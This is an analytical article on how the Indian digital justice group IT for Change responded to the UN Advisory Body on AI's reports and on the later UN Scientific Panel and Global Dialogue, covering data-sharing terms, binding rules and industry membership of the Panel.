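# IT for Change and the UN High-Level Advisory Body on AI

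## The Advisory Body, its two reports and IT for Change's part in the process

In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed 39 experts to the High-level Advisory Body on AI to recommend how countries might govern artificial intelligence together. The Advisory Body published an interim report that December and its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. UN member states have since created two of the institutions it proposed, a scientific panel and a recurring meeting on AI governance. IT for Change, a digital justice organisation based in India, took part in the Advisory Body's consultations during 2024 and has since argued about what should follow from them. Most of its arguments concern who controls the data and computing power behind AI, and what rich countries and large technology companies owe to developing countries, or the Global South.

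### The Advisory Body and its mandate

Secretary-General Guterres proposed an advisory body in a 2020 plan for digital cooperation and convened it for twelve months from 26 October 2023. The members came from 33 countries, and he chose them from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. They worked in governments, companies, civil society and universities. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's state secretary for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google. All members served in a personal capacity, so Manyika's agreement to a recommendation did not commit Google.

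The Advisory Body's terms of reference, reprinted in its final report, allowed it to analyse and recommend, and required it to respect "national, regional, and industry prerogatives". Only member states could turn a recommendation into an obligation or an institution. Both reports rest on a majority consensus, so no member had to endorse every point in them.

A small secretariat in the office of the UN's technology envoy supported the work, using money from donors. That office also ran the two expert surveys that IT for Change answered in 2024.

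### The interim report

The Advisory Body wrote the *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023) in under two months. It set out five principles for governing AI and seven jobs that one or more institutions would have to do, but chose not to propose any particular institution yet.

The first principle is that AI governance should include and benefit everyone, and the second is that it should serve the public interest. Under the third, countries should develop AI governance in step with data governance and promote data commons, which are pools of data open to many users. Under the fourth, governance should be universal, link existing institutions, and involve companies and civil society alongside governments. The fifth ties AI governance to the UN Charter, human rights law and the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 17 development aims for 2030.

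The seven functions run roughly from soft to hard:

1. Assess regularly where AI is heading, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate science.
2. Make different countries' rules work together, through a global framework that the UN would endorse.
3. Harmonise technical standards and methods of managing safety and risk.
4. Help people develop and use AI for economic and social benefit, through cooperation between governments, companies and others.
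5. Share talent, computing power, datasets and open-source models across borders.
6. Monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate the response to emergencies.
7. Hold states and companies to agreed norms.

The Advisory Body was ambivalent about the last of these. It wrote under its second principle that self-regulation was not enough and that "binding norms enforced by member states consistently are needed", but it said only that it could not rule out binding rules at the global level. It also guessed at how long each task would take to set up: six to twelve months for scientific assessment, one to two years for capacity-building, and three years for enforcement or verification.

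The Advisory Body announced in the United Nations' *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023) that the public could comment until 31 March 2024. By its own count, it received more than 250 written submissions from over 150 organisations and 100 individuals. It also held 18 "deep dives", expert meetings on single subjects, with more than 500 participants.

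The technology envoy's office added two surveys. For the AI Risk Pulse Check, in May, 348 experts from 68 countries rated how worried they were about 14 harms. Half of the experts were nationals of the UN's Western European and Others Group, which includes the United States, Canada and Australia; 72 were American and 16 Indian. Those from the rest of the world were more worried about most of the harms. The AI Opportunity Scan, in August, drew 121 replies from more than 1,000 invitations.

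### The final report

The Advisory Body released the final report on 19 September 2024. The report's case for a UN role starts with a count of which countries had joined seven prominent AI governance initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD's 2019 AI principles and the Bletchley Declaration from Britain's 2023 AI safety summit. Seven countries were party to all seven: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 118 were party to none, including 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Only one of the 118 was in Eastern Europe, and none were in the Western group.

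The first figure shows less than it seems to, because one of the seven initiatives is a statement by ministers of the Group of Seven, so no country outside the G7 could have been party to all seven. The figure of 118 is more reliable, but it also depends on the sample. The Advisory Body left out regional initiatives, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024, and countries of the Global South did have a say in the UN texts. The count therefore shows which countries are missing from the smaller groups, but not that they are excluded from AI governance altogether. India is not among the 118 because it belongs to the G20, whose AI principles are in the sample.

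To fill the gaps the Advisory Body made seven recommendations:

1. **Scientific panel.** Independent experts from many disciplines would volunteer their time to report every year on what AI can do, its risks and what remains uncertain, with shorter papers in between.
2. **Policy dialogue.** Governments and other parties would meet twice a year, on the margins of existing UN meetings, to compare their approaches and discuss the panel's findings.
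3. **Standards exchange.** Standards organisations, companies and civil society would keep a common register of definitions and standards and look for what is missing.
4. **Capacity development network.** Centres with UN affiliation would offer training, computing power and data to researchers, social entrepreneurs and public officials.
5. **Global fund for AI.** Public and private donors would contribute money, computing time or other resources for countries that cannot otherwise obtain them.
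6. **Global AI data framework.** A UN agency would start a process to agree principles, common standards and model contracts for the data that developers use to train AI.
7. **AI office.** A small team in the UN Secretariat, reporting to the Secretary-General, would support the other six and coordinate the UN's work on AI.

The list does not include an international AI agency, although the terms of reference had invited detailed proposals for one. The Advisory Body explained that, judging by its consultations, nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that member states had little interest in an expensive new organisation. It kept the option open and named developments that might change its assessment, including the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain, and systems in use that nobody can trace back to a person, company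 or state.

That decision left the interim report's harder functions largely without an institution to carry them out. Under the seven recommendations, states would share information about serious AI incidents voluntarily at the policy dialogue, and no institution would enforce anything.

### From two recommendations to two institutions

On 22 September 2024, three days after the final report came out, member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation annexed to a wider declaration, the Pact for the Future. In it they decided to establish a scientific panel on AI and to start a global dialogue on AI governance, which correspond to the Advisory Body's first two recommendations.

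Three days was too short for governments to have acted on the final report's advice. A first draft of the Compact already existed in April, according to an essay on the website Bot Populi. The Advisory Body had suggested an expert assessment modelled on the IPCC in December 2023. More likely, the two processes influenced each other for most of a year, and the final report gave detail and expert backing to ideas that governments were already close to accepting.

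The Compact left the design of both institutions open. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* gives the dates of the negotiations that followed in New York. Member states held a first informal consultation on 17 January 2025, and organisations could send written comments from 1 to 21 February. A first full draft appeared on 19 March, followed by four revisions. The last revision, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) of 17 July, limited both institutions to non-military uses of AI.

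The UN General Assembly adopted the final text, resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), without a vote on 26 August 2025. The Scientific Panel has 40 members, and the Global Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

The resolution covers only those two institutions. In the Compact, member states had made lesser commitments on some of the subjects of the other five recommendations. They agreed to encourage collaboration between standards organisations, and they asked the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development to set up a working group on data governance. IT for Change gained a formal seat on the working group, having had none on the Advisory Body.

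### IT for Change

IT for Change combines field projects in India with research and lobbying abroad. *A Note From The Directors*, its annual message for 2023–24, describes digital services that it helped develop for women farmers and informal workers in three Indian states, and an AI model for language teaching that it wants to keep under public ownership and local control. In the same year, its staff briefed diplomats at the UN in New York and lobbied in the negotiations on the Compact. Anita Gurumurthy, its executive director, sits on the Commission's working group on data governance and wrote a submission to the group on how to share the benefits of data (Gurumurthy, 2025). IT for Change also belongs to the Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition of civil society groups, mostly from the Global South, through which it began campaigning across different movements in 2023–24. The Forum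 says it has 45 member organisations.

Gurumurthy was not one of the 39 members of the Advisory Body. IT for Change dealt with it from outside, through written comments, two survey replies and one expert meeting. The texts that bear on the Advisory Body and its aftermath, in order of date, are these:

- **March 2024, IT for Change alone.** A response to the interim report, in which IT for Change asked for an approach to AI governance based on rights and for more attention to ecological harm.
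- **May 2024, Gurumurthy and research associate Merrin Muhammed Ashraf.** The Advisory Body invited Gurumurthy to its deep dive on data on 13 May. For that meeting Gurumurthy and Ashraf (2024) wrote *Data Considerations for the UN AI Advisory Body's Report*, on the terms on which countries and communities should share data.
- **May 2024, the same two authors.** A reply to the risk survey, *IT for Change's Response to the OSET's AI Risk Pulse Check Survey*, by Gurumurthy and Ashraf (OSET is the technology envoy's office). The survey was open from 13 to 25 May.
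- **August 2024, IT for Change alone.** A reply to the AI Opportunity Scan. The survey asked only about benefits, but IT for Change (2024) also used it to press for public funding and for rules against "data extractivism", its term for companies taking data from people and countries that get little of the value back.
- **Probably autumn 2024, authorship uncertain.** The Bot Populi essay on how civil society should follow up the Compact.
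- **February 2025, Global Digital Justice Forum.** A coalition text from the month in which the UN took written comments on the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.
- **April 2026, Global Digital Justice Forum.** A submission on the themes, structure and outcomes of the Global Dialogue.
- **July 2026, Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance.** A joint statement to the Global Dialogue with five demands, among them a public computing facility for developing countries. The Alliance is a network of 26 organisations from Africa, Asia and Latin America. CADE, a civil society project on digital governance, summarises the statement and dates the April submission in CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance issue a joint statement* (2026).

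IT for Change's August reply had little chance of altering the recommendations. The survey closed on 21 August, the Advisory Body had to finish by 31 August, and it published the final report on 19 September. The March response and the May submission arrived while drafting was still open, so they are more likely to have influenced the report, if IT for Change influenced it at all.

The coalition texts also need careful reading, because IT for Change is one of 45 members and a joint statement may include demands that it would not have put first or would have worded differently.

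The Bot Populi essay is harder to attribute to IT for Change. In a paper for the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development, Gurumurthy and Chami (2024) wrote that they had drawn on IT for Change's research and policy analyses, and cited a Bot Populi article as a leading example. This links the website to the organisation but doesn't show who wrote the essay. It is safest to treat the essay as close to IT for Change's thinking, but not as a signed position.

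IT for Change appears not to have published a separate response to the final report. The essay comes closest, since it uses the report's title, "Governing AI for Humanity", for its section on human rights and calls for civil society to press for public money for the proposed global fund. But it is about the Compact and does not go through the Advisory Body's recommendations one by one.

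## What IT for Change said about the interim report, and what the final report changed

In the interim report, the Advisory Body put opportunities ahead of risks. It argued that AI could speed up research, balance electricity grids and improve health care and farming, but that to benefit, a country also needs people who understand AI, computing power to train and run models, and data on its own population and conditions. The Advisory Body called these "enablers". The final report repeated this argument and counted governance as an enabler too, because rules can align incentives, create trust and make it easier for countries to work together. Without them, people could miss good uses of AI, and existing inequalities could grow.

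Some of the organisations that commented on the interim report shared this starting point, but others did not. Partnership on AI's *PAI’s Response to the UN’s Governing AI for Humanity Interim Report* (2024) opens by describing AI that frees workers from rote tasks and helps understaffed hospitals read scans. AlgorithmWatch, based in Berlin and Zurich, welcomed the principle that technology should serve the public interest in *If you want to help humanity, don't fall for “AI” hype* (2024), but complained of "a false balance between risks and opportunities". IT for Change's position was closer to AlgorithmWatch's.

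### The March 2024 response

IT for Change called the interim report "an important starting point" for filling a gap in global digital policy. But it objected to beginning with enablement because it thought this repeated the mistakes of the web platform era. In the 2000s and 2010s, many governments encouraged online platforms to grow and dealt with privacy, competition and working conditions later. By then, a few companies controlled search, social media and online retail in much of the world.

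The comparison is not entirely fair, since the Advisory Body also proposed functions for monitoring risks and enforcing norms. But the objection has some merit because, under the Advisory Body's timetable, help with using AI would have arrived before anyone could enforce rules on it.

IT for Change also described AI as a "paradigm" that shapes the economy, public debate and democracy. If that is right, a regulator who checks applications one at a time will miss much of what AI does. A hiring tool and a news feed might each pass inspection while the same few companies gain influence over who gets work and what people read.

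IT for Change wanted rights to stand whatever the level of risk. People assessing risk usually consider how likely and how serious a harm is, and whether safeguards can reduce it to an acceptable level. If a police force bought software that predicts who will commit a crime, a pure risk approach would allow it to make the software more accurate and carry on. Under IT for Change's approach, someone would first have to ask whether such predictions are compatible with the presumption of innocence, which better accuracy would not settle. IT for Change concluded that people should refuse some uses of AI altogether.

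IT for Change called rights "non-negotiable", which goes further than human rights law. Governments may restrict privacy or freedom of expression if the restriction is lawful, necessary and proportionate. Only a few rights, such as freedom from torture, allow no exceptions. The demand is easier to defend if it means that an agency or company cannot justify violating someone's rights by pointing to benefits for others.

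In its response, IT for Change also called for legally binding liability, so that people harmed by AI would not have to depend on companies' voluntary promises. It asked that the approach to rights address historical injustices and that the final report examine ecological harm more closely. It also argued that the right to self-determination implies a right to take part in democratic debate on the design, deployment and purpose of AI, and that nobody needs technical expertise to do so. Farmers, for example, can judge whether software should decide who gets a subsidy without knowing how it was trained.

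IT for Change supported its case by observing that only the fifth of the interim report's five guiding principles mentions rights. That is true of their wording, but it makes the report look weaker on rights than it was. The Advisory Body also sorted AI's risks by who is vulnerable to them, and included human rights and civil liberties as a category. The better criticism is that this list treated rights as one of many things AI might damage, without indicating that they limit what developers and governments may do.

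### The May 2024 submission on data

The interim report's third principle promoted data commons. In their submission for the expert meeting on 13 May, Gurumurthy and Ashraf argued that shared data needs conditions, because data open to everyone on equal terms mostly benefits the largest companies.

Anyone can download an open dataset, but only organisations with computing power, engineers and other data to combine it with can turn it into a competitive AI model. A large company has all of these, so it can clean the open data, add its own private data and train a model on the result. The original data stays open, but the company can keep the most valuable products, the improved dataset and the model, as trade secrets. Trade secret protection lasts as long as the owner keeps the secret, whereas a patent expires and requires the owner to publish how the invention works.

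IT for Change had made a similar complaint in its input to the first draft of the Pact for the Future, where it accused big companies of "free-riding on and enclosing publicly available data" while denying others access to data for innovation in the public interest.

Gurumurthy and Ashraf proposed several remedies:

- **Different duties for different actors.** What an organisation must share, and on what terms it may use shared data, would depend on who it is.
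- **Limits on purpose and time.** Users could use the data only for agreed purposes, and sunset clauses would end the permission after a set period.
- **Reciprocity.** Those who take from a shared pool would have to give something back.
- **Benefit-sharing.** Communities would have recognised authority over data collected from them and would receive part of the value that others make from it.

The model for the last of these is the Nagoya Protocol, a 2010 agreement under the UN's biodiversity convention. Under the protocol, a country can require a foreign company to get its consent before using, say, one of its medicinal plants, and to agree on how to share the benefits, which may be money, research results or training.

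Suppose a health ministry in a developing country publishes two million anonymised chest X-rays with their diagnoses. Under open access, a local university and a large foreign company can both download them. The university can afford to train a small model. The company adds millions of images from private hospitals, trains a much better model and sells it to clinics, including the ministry's own. The ministry pays the market price and cannot inspect the model or the corrected data.

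Under the rules Gurumurthy and Ashraf proposed, both users would sign terms first. The terms might let the company build diagnostic tools but not price health insurance, and they might expire after three years. The company might also have to give the ministry its corrected labels and either a discount or a share of revenue. The university could have lighter duties, perhaps only to publish its findings. Patients' communities would have a say in the terms.

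The company would still have an advantage, because conditions on data do not give the university more computing power. The conditions would give the ministry something to bargain with, unless other countries offered similar X-rays without them.

Enforcement would be difficult. Deleting the X-rays after three years would not remove what the model had learned from them, so the contract would have to cover the model too. The ministry would also need a way to find out whether a company had trained on its data. The Nagoya Protocol faced a similar problem with genetic sequences, which researchers can download from open databases without dealing with the country the organism came from. In 2022 the parties to the biodiversity convention agreed to set up a separate system for sharing the benefits of such sequences.

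Conditions on data access may also shut out the people they are meant to help. A large company has lawyers to negotiate access to fifty datasets, while a doctoral student or a start-up may give up because of the paperwork. Setting different duties for different users would partly answer this objection, but someone would have to decide who counts as small. A start-up can sign on easy terms and sell itself to a large company a year later, and a company can fund a university laboratory's work. The remedy is more plausible if there are a few standard licences, with rules for when a user's ownership changes, than if every ministry has to negotiate its own.

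### What the final report took up, softened or left out

The labels in the last column compare the final report with what IT for Change asked for. They do not imply that IT for Change caused any of the changes.

| Subject | Interim report | IT for Change | Final report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights | Fifth principle cites human rights law | No trading of rights against risk; refuse some uses | Rights "at the centre"; firm red lines only for military uses | Partly taken up |
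| Binding rules | Could not rule them out | Liability binding in law | No binding rules among the seven recommendations | Left out |
| Data | Promote data commons | Conditions, reciprocity, benefit-sharing | Model contracts, data trusts and marketplaces | Softened |
| Intellectual property | Little on how companies withhold training data | Stop companies enclosing shared data | Some disclosure, with protection for confidential data | Softened |
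| Environment | Touched on | Examine ecological harm further | Energy, water and minerals listed as risks | Taken up in the analysis only |
| Corporate concentration | Little on how data practices add to it | Prevent monopolies built on shared data | Named as a problem; competition law left to others | Softened |

On rights, the Advisory Body wrote that the fifth principle had drawn the strongest support from every group it consulted, including governments and companies. The Body made human rights a commitment across all seven recommendations. It also suggested that human rights law could be "a compass for defining pertinent risks", which brings rights into risk assessment. This still falls short of what IT for Change wanted, because a regulator could use rights to identify a risk and then accept it.

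In its final report, the Advisory Body called it essential to draw red lines around unlawful military uses of AI, including letting AI select and attack targets by itself. For civilian AI, it said only that such lines might one day become necessary, and gave the restrictions on human cloning as an example. The General Assembly later confined the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue to non-military matters, so the report's clearest prohibitions fall outside the mandate of both.

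The UN AI Advisory Body's press release for the interim report listed "developing binding accountability norms" among the functions of AI governance. The corresponding entry in the final report omits the word "binding" and reads "norm elaboration, compliance and accountability". In the final report's discussion, the Advisory Body wrote that fighting deepfakes would take binding commitments as well as voluntary ones, and that developers of open and closed AI systems need binding norms, but it made neither point a recommendation.

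The Advisory Body raised a concern about public participation similar to IT for Change's. It warned that leaving governance to a few developers, or to the countries that host them, would impose AI's effects on most people without giving them a say. It proposed bringing more governments and civil society organisations into the discussion, but none of its recommendations would give ordinary people a right to take part in decisions on AI.

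The environment got more attention in the analysis than in the recommendations. The Advisory Body held an expert meeting on the subject, noted that there are few agreed standards for AI's energy use, and warned that AI might worsen climate change. It suggested climate as a topic for the policy dialogue but did not propose limits on energy or water use, or a requirement to report that use.

In the May 2024 risk survey, 74 per cent of the experts were concerned or very concerned about inequalities from unequal control and ownership of AI. The Advisory Body hoped its proposals would favour a variety of small and medium-sized models over ever larger ones from ever fewer companies. It proposed giving more people access to data and computing power, and left competition law to national and regional authorities. IT for Change also wanted to limit what the largest companies can take.

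In one passage, the Advisory Body reported feedback very like IT for Change's criticism, that the interim report had not explained well enough how the sourcing, use and non-disclosure of training data threaten rights and lead to economic concentration. IT for Change may have contributed to that feedback, but the Advisory Body did not attribute it to anyone. It also reported that international and civil society organisations had asked for non-exclusive access to training data to support competition.

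### The global data framework and the dispute over interoperability

The final report comes closest to the May submission in its sixth recommendation, the global AI data framework. The Advisory Body described the market for training data as something of a "wild west", in which companies take what they can and hide it in opaque algorithms, or sign exclusive contracts. It wanted common standards for recording where training data comes from, which would help the health ministry find out who had used its X-rays. It also wanted ways to pay the people who hold or create data.

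One of its proposed mechanisms, the data trust, would allow much of what Gurumurthy and Ashraf asked for. People or organisations pool their data and set terms for who may use it and why, and trustees apply those terms. The ministry could put its X-rays in a trust on terms that include a time limit and a share of revenue. But a trust has power only over the data put in it. The framework would create no new rights over data, and its results "need not be binding law", so a company that had already copied the X-rays from the web would have no new obligations to the trust.

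The two sides also differ on secrecy. Gurumurthy and Ashraf saw companies as misusing intellectual property to enclose shared data. The Advisory Body supported disclosing at least the key elements of training data so that outsiders can understand a model and check its legal risks, but it also gave commercial confidentiality and intellectual property as reasons to protect data. It did not say whether disclosure or protection should prevail when a company's secrets are based on public data.

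A larger disagreement concerns "interoperability", which in data governance means arrangements that let data move between countries with different laws, for instance because each recognises the other's protections or both accept a common minimum. The Advisory Body made it a key principle of the data framework, and the Global Digital Compact also promotes it. A Bot Populi essay written while governments were still negotiating the Compact attacked the idea that interoperability is a "magic bullet" for data governance. It described both this idea and the Compact's reliance on private investment for digital infrastructure as neoliberal dogma.

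IT for Change argued that common rules tend to be the rules of whoever is strongest. In a passage drawn from a 2024 text by Gurumurthy and Chami, it called imposing one dominant approach to data on the majority of the world "a new form of imperialism". Countries weigh privacy, security, public innovation, private enterprise and cultural norms differently, and a country that has to adopt someone else's rules can no longer choose its own balance. In its input on the Pact, IT for Change wrote that rich countries had pushed for free data flows until developing countries became part of an unequal digital economy.

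There is also a good case for consistent data rules and cross-border access. A software company in Nairobi or Dhaka that wants to sell in twenty countries has to follow twenty sets of rules, with a smaller legal staff than Google's. Businesses, including small ones in developing countries, told the Advisory Body that fragmented governance and inconsistent standards raise their costs. They were talking about AI rules in general, but the same reasoning applies to data. Cross-border access could also give local start-ups training data they cannot find at home.

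In the August 2024 survey on AI's opportunities, about 70 experts who knew about lower-income countries rated 13 barriers to using AI there for economic activity and development. Poor infrastructure came first with 4.46 out of 5, limited access to existing datasets scored 4.17, and the lack of international governance, interoperability and standards came last with 3.71. These answers offer some support for IT for Change's view that interoperability is no magic bullet, though a score of 3.71 still means that most of the experts thought it important.

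The charge of imperialism does not fit the Advisory Body's proposal, which leaves national data protection laws unchanged and does not prescribe how existing rights apply across borders. The charge is more plausible as a criticism of what can happen in practice. The European Union, for example, lets personal data flow without extra safeguards only to countries whose data protection it judges adequate. Other countries can still write their own laws, but they have a strong commercial reason to copy European law. A small economy therefore benefits most from interoperability when it has a real part in writing the common terms.

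IT for Change's alternative starts with the question of who should benefit. Gurumurthy and Chami proposed "data solidarity" as a core principle, which combines reducing harm, increasing benefit, and individual and collective rights in data. In a later submission, Gurumurthy argued that data should be governed as a resource for development.

Both ideas are now part of the UN's work. The Advisory Body had suggested that a body such as the UN Commission on International Trade Law start the process on data, but in the Compact, member states gave it to the Commission on Science and Technology for Development. According to IT for Change's *Submissions to the UN CSTD Working Group on Data Governance*, the commission's working group divided its subject into four tracks, including one on principles and another on sharing the benefits of data. Member states also asked in the Compact for options to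 help data flow across borders, so the working group has to consider the aims of both sides.

The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies has developed a framework for data commons, with consultations in Bangalore and Pretoria in 2025. ODET (2026) lists the Advisory Body's final report among the policies it builds on, and draws on work on how communities can co-create and steward data. These roles come close to the authority over data that Gurumurthy and Ashraf wanted for communities, though stewardship need not include a share of the revenue.

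### Binding rules after the first Global Dialogue

IT for Change wanted governments to go further than any of this. In its input on the Pact, it asked for a high-level working group that would report to the General Assembly and recommend a binding global regime for data. Governments instead created a group with a mandate for "comprehensive dialogue".

The main objection to binding global rules is that states do not want them. The Advisory Body heard that institutions for monitoring and enforcement would need a treaty first, though some of those consulted asked for a new body with "muscle and teeth". But states have supported binding rules when the subject was narrower or the group smaller. By the Advisory Body's count, 120 states backed a new treaty on autonomous weapons, and the Council of Europe adopted a convention on AI and human rights in May 2024 that countries outside Europe can join.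 The objection is therefore strong against a general AI treaty in the near future, but weaker against rules on particular uses or on training data.

The Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition that includes IT for Change, took the demand for binding rules to the Global Dialogue in 2026. But the Dialogue cannot make law, and the summary of its Geneva meeting places no legal obligations on states or companies.

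The next opportunity to influence data governance is the working group on which Gurumurthy sits. The Compact encourages the group to report to the General Assembly by the eighty-first session, which opened in September 2026. The group can recommend rules on sharing the benefits of data, but they would be binding only if governments agreed.

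## What a UN scientific panel on AI should study, and who should sit on it

When IT for Change commented on the interim report in March 2024, it warned that models for new institutions, such as the IPCC and CERN, might lead AI governance in different directions. It did not ask for a scientific panel. The IPCC reviews climate research that others have published. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, runs experiments on equipment that its member states fund jointly, so an AI body modelled on CERN would do almost none of the work of one modelled on the IPCC.

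In February 2025, five months after governments had agreed in the Global Digital Compact to set up a panel, five members of the Global Digital Justice Forum made a detailed case in their response to a UN survey on the panel's design. The five were IT for Change, APC, Global Partners Digital, Derechos Digitales and Media Monitoring Africa. IT for Change's *Global Digital Justice Forum’s Submission to the UN Survey* gives their main points. Because it has five authors rather than 45, the text is probably closer to IT for Change's own views than the Forum's later statements are, though it is still a compromise.

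### The competing proposals

The UN AI Advisory Body proposed a panel of impartial experts because companies with expensive AI laboratories know far more about the technology than most governments do. Pooling the science for everyone would be cheaper than having each country repeat the work. The panel would also give researchers from rival countries and companies a "safe harbour" to compare their findings.

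The coalition considered AI inseparable from existing power structures, economic models, working conditions and geopolitics, so it believed a panel that studied only the technology would miss much of what matters. It wanted the panel to study AI's effects on human rights, society, the economy, politics and the environment, with attention to poorer regions and to groups such as Indigenous people. It also wanted the panel to recommend policies and contribute to a common approach to standards and regulation.

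The proposed panel would have at most 50 members, ten from each of the UN's five regional groups, and a co-chair from the Global South. It would include expertise in "small AI", which broadly means models that people can build and run without enormous computing power. It would also have a nomination committee and an advisory council. People backed by industry could not be members, though the panel could consult companies. Donors would have no influence over its mandate, agenda or decisions. People from regions with few resources would get financial support to take part.

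Business groups wanted the panel to have a narrower role and a different mix of members. The technology trade association CCIA argued that the panel should compile existing research, which would be quicker and cheaper than starting new projects. It asked for "pro-innovation" expertise and company representatives. In ICC (2025), the International Chamber of Commerce also wanted the panel to distil existing knowledge, including work by the OECD and national AI safety institutes, and pointed out that many breakthroughs come from companies. Both requests have a good argument behind them. A panel that has to report every year has little time for original research, and if none of its members has worked on a leading model, it may misjudge what such models can do.

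When the General Assembly met to appoint the Panel's members on 12 February 2026, the US representative asked for a recorded vote and called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. According to the meeting summary by the UN (2026), 117 states voted for the appointments, only the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Euronews (2026) reported that Russia, China and European allies of the United States voted in favour.

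The American objection has some basis even though the Panel has no power to regulate, because a scientific body can still shape law, as the IPCC has done in climate negotiations. If the UN's account of AI risk becomes the standard reference, countries with few AI companies will have helped make the case for regulating countries with many.

### How much the Panel should study

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, four months after its first meeting. It sorted its findings into seven domains, and all five of the coalition's kinds of impact fall within them.

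| Coalition's kind of impact | Closest domain in the preliminary report |
|---|---|
| Human rights | Human rights, information and democracy |
| Social | Societal applications (science, health, education and agriculture); cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety |
| Economic | Economic implications |
| Political | Human rights, information and democracy |
| Environmental | Security, systems and environmental implications |
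| No direct counterpart | AI science, advances and trajectories; management, governance and reliability |

The environment received the least attention. It shares about three pages of the report with security, and none of the eight main findings is about it. Concentration of power received much more. One of the eight findings is that only a handful of actors have trained the most advanced models, and the Panel warned that such concentration could undermine democratic accountability. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the Panel, went further at the launch, saying that the forces driving AI forward "are not the forces that will deliver its benefits" (quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

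In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) criticised how the Panel dealt with power. The Panel defined AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act", and Salvaggio objected that this leaves out the people who develop and train them. Policymakers who copy the definition could lose sight of who is accountable. The criticism is fair about the definition but less so about the whole report, which also says that many decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms".

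Covering seven domains in 18 pages limited how deeply the Panel could treat each one, though. The IPCC takes six or seven years over each assessment, and its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES, takes about three, partly so that outsiders can review the drafts. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, makes this comparison in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The Panel can add some depth in thematic briefs, but these get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report.

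The case for new research is stronger than the business groups allowed, because a summary of existing studies has the same gaps as the studies themselves. The Scientific Panel acknowledged that most evidence on AI's effects comes from rich, English-speaking settings, and that economists have mainly studied advanced economies, large firms and formal jobs. Its own example of how the same technology can have different effects under different institutions compared two rich countries. Employment among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15 per cent in relative terms, while Danish workers saw almost no change. That comparison is little guide to how AI affects a garment worker in Dhaka or a street trader in Lagos.

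Summaries can also leave out the context for numbers. The Panel, citing a UN trade agency, said that 118 countries are "not engaged in major AI governance discussions". The Advisory Body's count produced the same number, but it covered only seven initiatives and excluded the UN's own.

On this point the UN General Assembly sided with business and gave the Panel the task of "synthesizing and analysing existing research". The Panel can identify gaps in that research, as it did in its report, but someone else will have to fund the studies that fill them.

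### Whether to keep industry out

The Assembly did not adopt the coalition's ban, but it excluded UN employees and allowed no more than two members with the same affiliation. Judging by the short biographies in the UN's *Panel Members*, five of the 40 members work for large companies: Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank. Three others help run smaller firms, and another three founded or co-founded technology companies but now work mainly elsewhere. Eleven members therefore have some tie to industry, not counting research grants.

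It is unclear which of the last six the coalition would have excluded. Vukosi Marivate, a professor at the University of Pretoria, co-founded the company Lelapa AI and Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages. The coalition wanted this kind of experience with small AI on the Panel, but a strict ban might have excluded him.

A ban would also deprive the Panel of some knowledge that only developers have. Companies produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, so few academics have trained a leading one. Someone from Google DeepMind can tell colleagues on the Panel when a published test score is misleading or when a proposed safeguard would fail in practice. The coalition would have let the Panel question developers, but people outside the industry do not always know what to ask.

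But the most important information is confidential, and an employee who joins the Panel in a personal capacity cannot simply hand it over. The Panel has four members from large US technology firms, yet it reported that companies largely design the safety tests for their own systems, and that government experts mainly get the test data developers choose to share. The Assembly gave the Panel no power to demand more data. Laws that force companies to disclose their test results would help far more than adding another industry member to the Panel.

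Some proposals would have limited industry's role without banning it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested an industry advisory council and at most three experts with industry links in each working group. Global Partners Digital, one of the coalition's five authors, accepted independent experts nominated by the private sector in a separate submission with ECNL (2025), a European civil society group, so not all five treated a complete ban as essential. A cap seems better than a ban, provided that members stay out of drafting on matters in which their employer has a direct stake.

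The Panel's weakest provision is the one on conflicts of interest. The Bot Populi essay on the Compact complained that governments did not say how competing interests would be weighed, and the UN General Assembly's resolution of August 2025 only partly addressed this. Candidates have to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members have to keep doing so. But the Assembly did not require anyone to publish these disclosures, and it did not say who judges them or when a member must step aside.

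The gap already mattered when the Assembly voted on the members. Ukraine abstained because of "serious reservations" about the Russian nominee's links to a state-owned bank, but the Assembly appointed the nominee along with the other 39. Britain's representative asked the members to agree on and publish their own procedures. At the IPCC and IPBES, by contrast, a meeting of all member states decides the rules on conflicts of interest, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article.

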